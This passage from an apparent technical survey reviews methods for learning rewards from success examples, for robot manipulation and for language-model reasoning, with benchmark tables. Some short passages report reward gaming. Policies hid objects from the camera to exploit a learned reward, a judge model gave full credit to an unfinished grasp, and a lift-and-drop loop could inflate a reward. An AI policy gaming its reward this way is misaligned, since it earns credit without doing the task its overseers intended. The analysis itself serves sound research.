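For example, a good classifier might give 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure. Labelling a success as a failure adds −log 0.1, or 2.30, to the loss, and labelling a failure as a failure adds −log 0.9, or 0.11. If half the policy's images are successes, the average over all of them is 1.20. Subtracting half of 2.30 leaves 0.05, the real failures' share of the loss (half of 0.11). The subtraction therefore removes the penalty for recognising the robot's successes.

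The full loss adds η times the average loss from calling the success examples successes. A large neural network can memorise the success examples and become so certain of them that the subtracted term grows very large and makes the difference negative, which a real loss can't be. Xu and Denil therefore use a version of the method that stops the difference from falling below a set floor.

They tested it in simulation on walking, lifting and stacking, with 50 to 200 recordings of a trained expert as the success examples. The reward networks saw camera images, while the policies received exact positions, so that differences in the results would come from the reward. On walking, all the methods came close to the expert. On lifting and stacking, the new loss clearly outperformed GAIL, even though they had strengthened GAIL with randomly distorted images to prevent memorising. The new loss did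 not reach the best possible performance on stacking.

The cause was that GAIL's discriminator had memorised particular recordings rather than learned what lifting looks like. As training on the lifting task went on, it continued to recognise the expert recordings it had trained on but gave falling probabilities to expert recordings kept out of training. The positive-unlabelled classifier recognised both sets throughout, and it classified more of the policy's attempts as successes as the policy improved.

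The weak point is η, because the classifier calls everything a failure if η is set too low and a success if it is set too high. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The true share of successes starts near zero and rises during training, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose it by trying several values. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot each value would require hours of practice.

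They used the same loss to protect rewards learned from recorded reward values, which policies had exploited by hiding objects from the camera. A second classifier learns which states resemble the reward network's training data, and the reward is zero in all other states. In the lifting task, the reward then dropped as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, and the policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

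### Learning the value without a reward

A success classifier evaluates only the current image, so a reinforcement learning algorithm must then learn which actions lead to success later. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines these two stages. Its classifier C takes a state and an action and predicts whether the task will be completed in the future. C is a value function learned directly from success examples, without a separate reward function.

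They define C so that the ratio C/(1 − C) equals the probability of future success, discounted so that later success counts for less. This ratio obeys a rule like the one for ordinary values:

ratio now = (1 − γ) × (probability that the task is done now) + γ × (expected ratio at the next step)

The first term takes the place of the reward. Nobody knows this probability, but the training procedure doesn't need it. It uses two kinds of data:

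- The success examples get the label 1, with a weight of 1 − γ. Since they are single states, the current policy supplies an action for each.
- Every step that the robot has recorded gets the label γw/(1 + γw), with a weight of 1 + γw, where w is the classifier's own ratio at the next step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the classifier outputs 1/3 for the next step, so the ratio w is 0.5. The label for the present step is 0.45/1.45, or 0.31. An output of 0.31 gives a ratio of 0.45, which is 0.9 times the ratio one step later. For the step before that, the ratio is about 0.41. Predictions of success therefore spread backwards from the examples to the actions that lead towards them, and the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest C.

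Eysenbach and colleagues also describe an ambiguity that affects every method based on success examples. Suppose a person tidies a room and takes 100 pictures of the result, 80 with the objects on an eye-level shelf and 20 with them on the bottom shelf. If the person used both shelves equally often, the eye-level shelf is four times as likely to count as success. But the pictures would be the same if both shelves were equally good and the person used the eye-level shelf four times as often.

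Their method resolves this by assuming that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data, and they point out that VICE makes the same assumption without stating it. If the robot works mostly near the floor, the method will then rate the upper shelf as much better, and the robot may struggle needlessly to reach it. They also analyse a cautious alternative, in which the policy must do well under the least favourable assumption about the person. Such a policy tries to reach many of the success examples, not just the easiest ones, so it still works if some of them are mislabelled.

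With 200 success examples per task, the method did better than VICE, the positive-unlabelled reward and several other methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. On some of them, such as hammering a nail and picking an object out of a bin, the other methods made no progress. The method also learned three tasks from images. In one, the robot had to reach for an object whose size changed with each attempt, so the robot could never exactly reproduce an example image.

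On harder tasks, all the methods, including this one, performed poorly when learning from images. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the classifier's outputs are not reliable as probabilities, although the policies trained on them work well. Another drawback of skipping the reward is that C predicts the future success of one policy in one environment. If a wall moves or the robot loses a leg, there is no separate reward for training a new policy. A plain success classifier would still apply, because it detects only whether the task is done.

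### One classifier per task

Current systems for training real robots have largely returned to the plain recipe. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package for reinforcement learning on robot arms that lets users choose a plain classifier with log p as the reward, VICE, or a hand-written reward. The researchers used plain classifiers to train an arm to press a cable into a clip and to move an object between two bins. They wrote the reward by hand for plugging a component into a circuit board, because the gripper held the component rigidly and its position was enough to tell whether the component was in place.

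Training for all three tasks started from 20 demonstrations, and the resulting policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the bins. The bin task needed two policies, one to move the object over and another to bring it back for the next attempt, each with its own classifier. Policies that imitated 100 demonstrations did much worse. The hand-written and learned rewards worked equally well on the kinds of task that suited them.

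*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor system, HIL-SERL, which adds a person who watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. The reward for each task comes from a classifier trained on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A person collects these images in around five minutes by steering the arm through about ten attempts. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images. If it makes noticeable mistakes, the person records more images of the kind it gets wrong.

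HIL-SERL gives a reward of 1 when the classifier recognises success and 0 otherwise, rather than log p, minus a small hand-written penalty for opening or closing the gripper unnecessarily. Discounting makes the policies fast, even though the reward has no term for speed. In one task, the robot inserts a memory card into a computer's motherboard, choosing ten actions per second with γ = 0.97. The trained policy took 4.8 seconds on average, and a policy trained to imitate people took 8.3 seconds. At the start of an attempt, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or 0.23, and one after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08.

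The system succeeded in every test trial of its tasks, which included assembling a shelf, flipping an object in a pan and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Imitation with the same amount of human help succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average.

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no guidance before the first success, so people have to provide that guidance. The researchers used three tasks to test how much this matters.

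| Human help during training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier in HIL-SERL saves people from writing a reward, but they still have to show the robot how to earn it. HIL-SERL's success therefore doesn't show that a classifier alone is enough to learn a task.

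Human demonstrations and corrections may also explain why a classifier trained beforehand works here, although it failed on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks. They keep the robot near states like those in the classifier's training images, so the robot has fewer chances to find images that fool the classifier. This explanation is untested, because Singh and colleagues compared a frozen classifier with VICE only on robots without such help, and none of these studies repeated the comparison on robots that had it.

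False successes are still the main danger. If a classifier labelled 1% of failure images as successes, and these errors were independent, a failed attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of containing at least one false success. In practice the errors cluster in images that look almost right, such as a card only halfway into its slot.

NVIDIA researchers Johannsmeier and Narang (September 2026) therefore collect such images on purpose in *PAKT*, a system for industrial assembly. While the robot moves, a person holds down a button whenever the task is complete, and the computer labels those images as successes and all others as failures. Each task has its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures. The failures include parts that are only partly inserted or sit at an angle, and memory cards that touch the wrong slot. The researchers then freeze the classifier,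 and the robot gets a reward of 1 only if p is above 0.85.

| | Singh and colleagues | HIL-SERL | PAKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images per task | 80 | about 200 | about 1,500 |
| Failure images | the robot's own | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Classifier | keeps learning | trained beforehand | trained beforehand |
| Reward | gradual | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Other help from people | 25 to 75 answers | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections | 20 demonstrations, corrections |

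On four tasks, including inserting a power connector into a data-centre computer, PAKT's policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. HIL-SERL, which the researchers ran for comparison, succeeded in 85% to 100%. On the memory card task, HIL-SERL averaged 88% over five training runs, whereas its inventors had reported 100% on their own setup. Both systems used the same kind of reward, so the reward doesn't explain the difference between them. PAKT changes the controller that moves the arm and lets people guide the arm by hand instead of with a joystick-like device.

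HIL-SERL is still a common point of comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) used it as a baseline on five real-robot tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites it as a leading example of robot learning with human help, but criticises such systems for not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees. A classifier trained on a few hundred pictures of one workbench is likely to have the same weakness. Even so, collecting new pictures takes about five minutes, compared with an hour or more of robot practice, so engineers automating a single task have little to gain from a classifier that covers many.

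## General-purpose reward models for robots

A household robot might have to follow hundreds of instructions, and training a separate success classifier for each one would be a lot of work. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, neural networks that take in text along with images or video and output text. Training on vast amounts of internet material lets these models recognise a mug or a drawer without any pictures from the robot's workbench. Given a video and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", the same model can score success or progress for every task.

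Progress is harder to judge than success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the same image can represent different amounts of progress under different instructions. If a drawer is open and empty, the task "open the drawer" is complete, but only the first step of "put the spoon in the drawer" is done. A single image may also leave out relevant history, such as whether the robot has already wiped a table that looks clean.

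### Scoring a whole attempt

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models as reward networks, with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters. Each takes the task instruction and a video of a complete attempt, and outputs a score for the final state.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
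| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues chose this five-level scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained a model to predict either success (yes or no), progress as a number between 0 and 1, or progress in five levels, and used the predictions as the reward for improving a policy. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. A likely reason is that a slight misjudgement moves a five-level score by one level but can turn a failure into a full success on a yes-or-no scale. They preferred five levels to a continuous score because people can label them more consistently.

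The mean absolute error measures the model's accuracy as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If the correct scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the model outputs 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. In the simulated tasks, versions of the model with a lower error on unseen videos tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

### Making failures out of successes

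Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of them are successes, and a model trained only on successes can reach a perfect training score by outputting 5 every time. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from the same videos in two ways.

Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove gets a 5 under its original instruction. It gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did move the pepper, and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans four ways it could fall short of an instruction, one for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects sets of instructions that don't match the scale. This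 reverses hindsight experience replay, an older technique that turns failed attempts into successes by relabelling them with a goal the robot happened to reach.

Clipping keeps the instruction but cuts the video short. If the pepper video stops while the pepper is still in the air, the attempt looks incomplete and gets a lower score. GPT-5 mini also checks this score.

The researchers added RoboArena, a set of recordings, including real failures, in which people had tested policies on one type of robot and scored their progress. In total there were 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples. The test examples had different task descriptions, and a person had checked each example. The table shows the error of the 4B model after training on different parts of the data. All three trained versions used RoboArena and the successful demonstrations.

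| Artificial failures in training | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Model before any reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| None | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Relabelling | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Relabelling and clipping | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse on the benchmark as a whole. But adding them made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with real failures. The benchmark's other failures were made by the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training data, so part of the improvement may only reflect practice at recognising such failures. The results don't show how far the improvement carries over to real failures on other robots.

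### Comparison with larger models

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmark, including their own two, and the table shows a selection. Qwen3-VL is the model they started from, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained specifically for robotics.

| Rank | Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
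| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model helped create and check the labels, and the people who verified the test examples saw its reasoning. That may be why it ranks above the larger GPT-5. RoboArena is a fairer test because people gave the original scores. Both RoboReward models outperformed all the leading general models there, but the 8B model's advantage over the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B shrank from 0.227 to 0.079. RoboArena has little influence on the ranking because the overall error weights more than twenty datasets equally.

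### From better scores to better policies

The researchers then used the 8B model to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The arm started with a policy that had been trained on demonstrations and occasionally succeeded. It practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. They repeated the training with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and again with scores from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

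| Source of the reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. On the monkey task, its lead over the Gemini model (10 successes against 2) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the person's lead over RoboReward (15 against 10) could be partly due to chance.

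Some mistakes do much more harm than others, so the gap between the two models' errors on the benchmark, 0.67 and 0.91, may matter more than it seems to. The Gemini model gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper sank beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel, so a robot could earn the full reward without letting go of it.

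### Why elapsed time misleads

RoboReward scores only complete attempts, so it gives no indication of which part went wrong. Many other models score every frame, and to train them researchers need a label for every frame. The cheapest label is the share of a successful demonstration that has passed:

progress = t / T

where t is the time of the frame and T the length of the video. This works tolerably well if the demonstration is smooth. Suppose, however, that a robot is putting a cup on a shelf in a 20-second video. It drops the cup after 12 seconds, 60% of the way through, then picks it up and finishes the task. The table compares the elapsed-time label with one that follows the actual state of the task, on a scale where a grasped cup counts as 0.4 and a cup held at the shelf as 0.8.

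| Time | Event | Elapsed-time label | Label from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The arm is at rest | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 6 s | The robot grasps the cup | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 11 s | The cup reaches the shelf | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| 12 s | The cup falls back onto the table | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| 16 s | The robot grasps the cup again | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 20 s | The cup stands on the shelf | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If the reward is the change in progress, the fall gets +0.05 under the elapsed-time label and −0.8 under the other label, because elapsed time adds 0.05 every second whatever the robot does. The two grasps look almost identical but have labels of 0.30 and 0.80, so a network trained to minimise squared error on single frames will tend to output about 0.55 for both. Elapsed time also cannot label a failed attempt, because there is no successful ending to count towards.

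### Rewinding, comparing and asking

ReWiND (2025), by Jiahui Zhang, Luo and colleagues, adds examples of falling progress by playing parts of demonstrations backwards. A video that runs forward to its 60% mark and then back to its 20% mark gets labels that rise to 0.6 and fall to 0.2. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed videos can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, a rewound video might show the gripper carrying a cup back to the table, whereas a cup that slips may tip over and roll away.

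Robometer (2026), by Anthony Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, keeps elapsed-time labels but also trains on comparisons between attempts. Comparisons make failed attempts usable as training data, because it is hard to say whether a failed attempt achieved 30% or 50% of a task but easy to say that it went worse than a successful one. According to *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 recordings.

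Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, don't train a reward model at all. They give an existing vision-language model the video up to the present moment, with a statement that the robot completes the instructed task, and ask whether the statement is true. Language models produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

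r = log P(True)

This avoids asking the model to write a percentage, which openly available models do badly. With Qwen3-VL 8B, the rank correlation between the scores and the order of frames in successful videos was 0.94. An earlier method that asks the same model to write percentages reached 0.32, and Robometer reached 0.86.

A reward that simply increased with time would score a perfect 1 on that test, so Chen and colleagues also paired successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a probability of about 0.19 to 0.006, so the rewards depend on the task as well as the time. They also used the rewards to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations in behaviour cloning. Across six tasks on a real arm, the average share of subtasks completed rose from 48% to 68%. The method is sensitive to the wording and formatting of the question,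 and it worked less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because Google's interface imposes a chat format.

### Learning from successful demonstrations alone

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, use neither failures nor progress labels. From successful demonstrations, their network learns to predict how the scene should change over the next half second. An image encoder turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, so the change is a vector with a direction and a length. The reward compares the actual change with the predicted one:

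reward = c × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are opposite), and m is the shorter length divided by the longer. The reward is 1 if the scene changes exactly as predicted, 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 if it changes in the right direction but only half as much, about −0.3 if nothing moves, and −1 if it changes by the right amount in the opposite direction.

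The reward therefore falls when a robot stalls or drops something, and rises again once the robot resumes the task. But gains and losses don't cancel as they do in potential shaping. Suppose a robot lifts a cup over ten half-second intervals, for a total reward of up to 10, then drops it, undoing all ten changes in one interval. With c = −1 and m = 0.1, the drop lowers the total by only 0.37. In principle, a policy could keep increasing its total reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping the cup.

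The simulated tests offered little opportunity for this, because the tasks were closing a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward reached nearly 100% success on both. Policies trained with Robo-Dopamine, a progress model trained on over 3,400 hours of robot data, learned neither task, although the model's reward often rose. On the microwave task, the 20% of saved policies with the highest reward from each model had a true success rate of 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

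On four real-robot tasks, policies trained with Dream2Reward's scores succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials, compared with 28% for Robometer, 22.5% for Robo-Dopamine and 17% for imitation alone. The improvement over imitation is clear, but the lead over Robometer is small enough to be due to chance.

### Labels that fall and recover

To learn from real mistakes, a model needs recordings that contain them. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced ReSTEP, a set of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. In 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. Annotations mark the stages of the task and the frames in which something goes wrong. The progress label rises steadily through each stage, and during an error it falls in each frame by

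fall per frame = min(α, v / L)

where α is the previous rise per frame, v is the progress when the error starts and L is the number of frames it lasts. Suppose progress stands at 0.5 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame when an error of 20 frames begins. Since v / L is 0.025, the label falls by 0.01 per frame to 0.3. If the stage normally ends at 0.8 and 40 frames of it remain, the label then climbs by 0.0125 per frame. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts rather than how much work it undoes. A drop that takes five frames lowers the label by at most 0.05 in this example, even if the robot has to start again.

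The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier images and outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If the current image could belong to either of two stages, the probabilities have two peaks, and REMORA picks the one closest to its previous estimate. An average would fall between the peaks and match neither stage. On the bottle task, which has most of the mistakes, picking the closest peak rather than the median reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier model, SARM, had an error of 3.5 points when trained on the same labels, so the new design made only a modest difference. Both models were trained for one task at a time.

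Liu and colleagues presented a more general model, Yuheng, in November 2026. It receives the instruction and a few reference images from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value. For every new image, it assigns a probability to each reference image and estimates progress as the average of their values, weighted by these probabilities. If two reference images with values of 0.4 and 0.8 each get a probability of 0.5, the estimated progress is 0.6. Large multimodal models labelled the 16,321 training recordings using a written rubric for each task, so the labels stay flat when a robot stalls and fall when it drops something.

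In one test video, a robot lifts a fork and drops it outside the box it was meant for. The correct progress falls from 70% to 0% between two frames. Yuheng's estimate fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's was 71% after the drop.

To measure how much the labels matter, Liu and colleagues also trained the same network with elapsed time as the label. This raised the average error from 11.3 to 21.9 percentage points for their 4B version and from 9.8 to 24.6 for the 27B version. The training data also differed, because the elapsed-time versions could learn only from successful recordings. Still, the larger network did worse than the smaller one when both used elapsed time, so adding parameters did not compensate for the poorer labels.

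### The latest benchmark figures

Liu and colleagues tested these models on 1,101 recordings of 90 unfamiliar tasks, and 60% of the recordings showed failed attempts. The agreement score in the table combines how well a model orders pairs of frames with how often it places the final state in the correct third of the progress scale. The next column gives the final-state result separately. GRM 2.0 is the successor to Robo-Dopamine, and GPT-6 Astra is a general model from OpenAI.

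| Model | Agreement | Final state correct | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng 27B | 75.7% | 78.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 80.9% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng 4B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 11.3 |
| GRM 2.0 8B | 64.9% | 73.1% | 21.9 |
| Robometer 4B | 63.5% | 54.6% | 22.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 61.3% | 57.3% | 18.5 |

The conditions favoured Yuheng. Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra received all the reference images with their progress values, while GRM 2.0 received only the first and last images, and RoboReward and Robometer received only the instruction. The benchmark's labels, though checked by people, also came from the same procedure as Yuheng's training labels. GPT-6 Astra still matched Yuheng on agreement without special training, so a strong general model with a good example may now do about as well as a specialised one. However, GPT-6 Astra is much larger than Yuheng and slower to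 run on every frame of robot practice.

Even the best models misjudge the final state in about a fifth of the recordings. Accuracy also varies greatly between robots and scenes. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 on one dataset to 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel, more than twice its overall average.

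Long tasks remain difficult too. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward for short tasks and left multi-stage tasks to future work. In the Dream2Reward experiments, the robot put a cucumber on a plate in 56% of trials but completed a task with a pressure cooker and vegetables in only 18%. Part of that gap must come from task length, since longer tasks give any policy more chances to fail.

### Training a policy from nothing

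*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) gave the models a harder test by training policies on 75 simulated tasks without demonstrations, using different rewards.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules checking each step | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model checking each step | 49.0% |
| True success signal at the end | 8.8% |
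| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

RoboReward did about as well as the true success signal, the most one can expect from a model that scores only complete attempts. A policy that never succeeds by chance learns little from either RoboReward or the true signal. The starting policy on Lee and colleagues' real robot already succeeded occasionally. TOPReward and Robometer can score an attempt in progress, but they did worse.

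RoboStep divides a task into steps such as reaching, grasping and placing. A language model writes reward code for each step, and a vision-language model decides only when to switch to the next step's reward, by judging whether the current step is complete. The reward code uses exact positions from the simulator, which the other models don't receive, so comparing RoboStep with them doesn't isolate the benefit of working in steps. The comparison does show that scores from current video models are far from enough to train these policies from scratch.

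The explicit steps also help policies recover from disturbances. When the researchers disturbed trained policies mid-task, the policies recovered in only 1.5% of trials if the step counter could not move back, but in 76% if a vision-language model compared the current image with an earlier one and reset the counter.

The researchers also added errors to the step checks on a set of simulated tasks to measure the effect of wrong judgements. With perfect checks, the policies succeeded in 94% of trials. When 30% of completed steps were wrongly rejected, success fell only to 66%, because the robot could usually try again. When 30% of incomplete steps were wrongly accepted, success fell to 21.8%, because the robot collected a bonus and moved on to placing an object it had not yet grasped.

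## Learning to reward reasoning from expert solutions

Reward networks can score text as well as robot behaviour, for example a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The language model is the policy, the state is the question and the text generated so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. An expert's worked solution is a demonstration, and each of its tokens is the expert's action given the text before it. One can also treat a whole solution step as a single action.

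The next state is always the old text with the new token added, so the dynamics are known exactly and only the reward is missing. A computer can generate thousands of attempts without a robot or a simulator.

### Why fine-tuning may not be enough

The usual way to learn from expert solutions is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each expert token given the expert's text before it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behaviour cloning, so it suffers from covariate shift. When the model is used, it continues its own text, which may contain a mistake no expert made. The demonstrations rarely show how to notice a mistake and backtrack.

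Many expert answers also come without the reasoning behind them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) notes that the probability of such an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. This sum, like the partition function for a robot arm, has too many terms to compute.

An exact checker can supply the reward for many mathematics and programming problems. Cai and colleagues list analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis among the tasks that have no such checker. There are often many expert examples of this kind of work, such as the highly rated answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Sun and van der Schaar also give the examples of medical records paired with a doctor's prescriptions, and conversations between customers and experienced support staff.

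### Choosing the best of several answers

The obvious way to learn a reward from expert solutions is to train a discriminator to tell the expert's answers from the model's. Sun and van der Schaar warn that this discriminator may learn to recognise where an answer came from rather than how good it is. If the experts favour certain verbs or a certain layout, the discriminator can detect these more easily than quality, and a policy can imitate them without improving its answers.

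To fix this, they leave the expert's own text out of the discriminator's training data. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then use the fine-tuned model's answers as the success examples and the original model's answers as the failures. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so the discriminator has fewer irrelevant differences to rely on.

They tested this on requests that call for helpful or harmless answers, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each request, and they used the reward to pick one. Publicly available reward models rated these picks higher than those made with two discriminators trained on GPT-4's own text. The table shows how often GPT-4, as a second judge, preferred the chosen answer to an alternative.

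| Alternative | Task | Chosen answer better | Tie | Alternative better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no selection | Harmless | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned model, no selection | Helpful | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Answer chosen by a reward learned from human preferences | Harmless | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Answer chosen by a reward learned from human preferences | Helpful | 32% | 30% | 38% |

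The learned reward clearly improved on fine-tuning and roughly matched a reward that needed people to compare answers. However, GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so a reward for sounding like GPT-4 might have done well in this test too. Sun and van der Schaar used the reward only to choose among finished answers, so they didn't test whether a policy trained on it would exploit its errors.

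### A critic for worked solutions

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, October 2025) introduced R-AIRL, which does train a policy and is designed for multi-step reasoning. Like AIRL, it uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's output. But its discriminator, called the critic, is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's separate reward and shaping terms, so the proof that AIRL recovers the true reward doesn't apply to R-AIRL.

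The critic is a copy of the language model that outputs a probability for each token instead of predicting the next one. It learns from four kinds of solution:

- The expert's solutions count as good.
- The policy's solutions also count as good if they end in the same answer as the expert's.
- The policy's other solutions count as bad.
- Corrupted copies of the expert's solutions count as bad. For arithmetic problems, a program flips a plus or minus sign, changes a number or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For other subjects, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

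Each label therefore covers both text written by the policy and text in the expert's style, so a text's origin is a poor predictor of its label.

Fanconi and colleagues compared having the critic score only the last token, every 15th token or every token. Suppose a solution has 60 tokens and goes wrong in the second quarter, and the critic's outputs at tokens 15, 30, 45 and 60 are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards at these tokens are 2.2, −1.4, −1.4 and −2.2. If the critic scores every 15th token, each reward also applies to the 14 tokens before it, and the average is −0.7. If it scores only the last token, the reward is −2.2.

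During training, the policy generates eight solutions to the same problem, and the token rewards within each solution are averaged. Solutions that score above the group's mean are made more likely, and those below it less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same adjustment, so the policy gets no information about which step went wrong, even though each token has its own score. Training alternates three critic updates with one policy update, and stored earlier solutions keep the critic from forgetting old mistakes.

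### Training results

The researchers used three sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason is based on medical exams. Language models wrote the demonstrations for MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the trained models answered correctly on the first attempt.

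| Questions and model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, whole answer | R-AIRL, interval | R-AIRL, token | Exact checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
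| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The whole-answer reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but the gains are clearly larger than the margins of error only on GSM8K. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before training. Fine-tuning can make a capable model worse, as Cai and colleagues found on harder mathematics, so a method can beat fine-tuning without teaching the model anything. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, every version scored between 2% and 5%, too low to tell the methods apart.

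Token-level rewards were the least stable, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors on individual tokens. The labels probably contribute too, because they mark every token in a wrong solution as bad, including those in correct steps before the mistake.

Comparing the policy's final answer with the expert's amounts to using an exact checker on questions like these, provided the expert is right, although Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external checker. Using a checker directly as the reward gave a higher score in all nine cases, so the critic is an unnecessary step when training on such questions. It is more useful when the model is given a new question and nobody has the answer yet.

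### Choosing answers and locating errors

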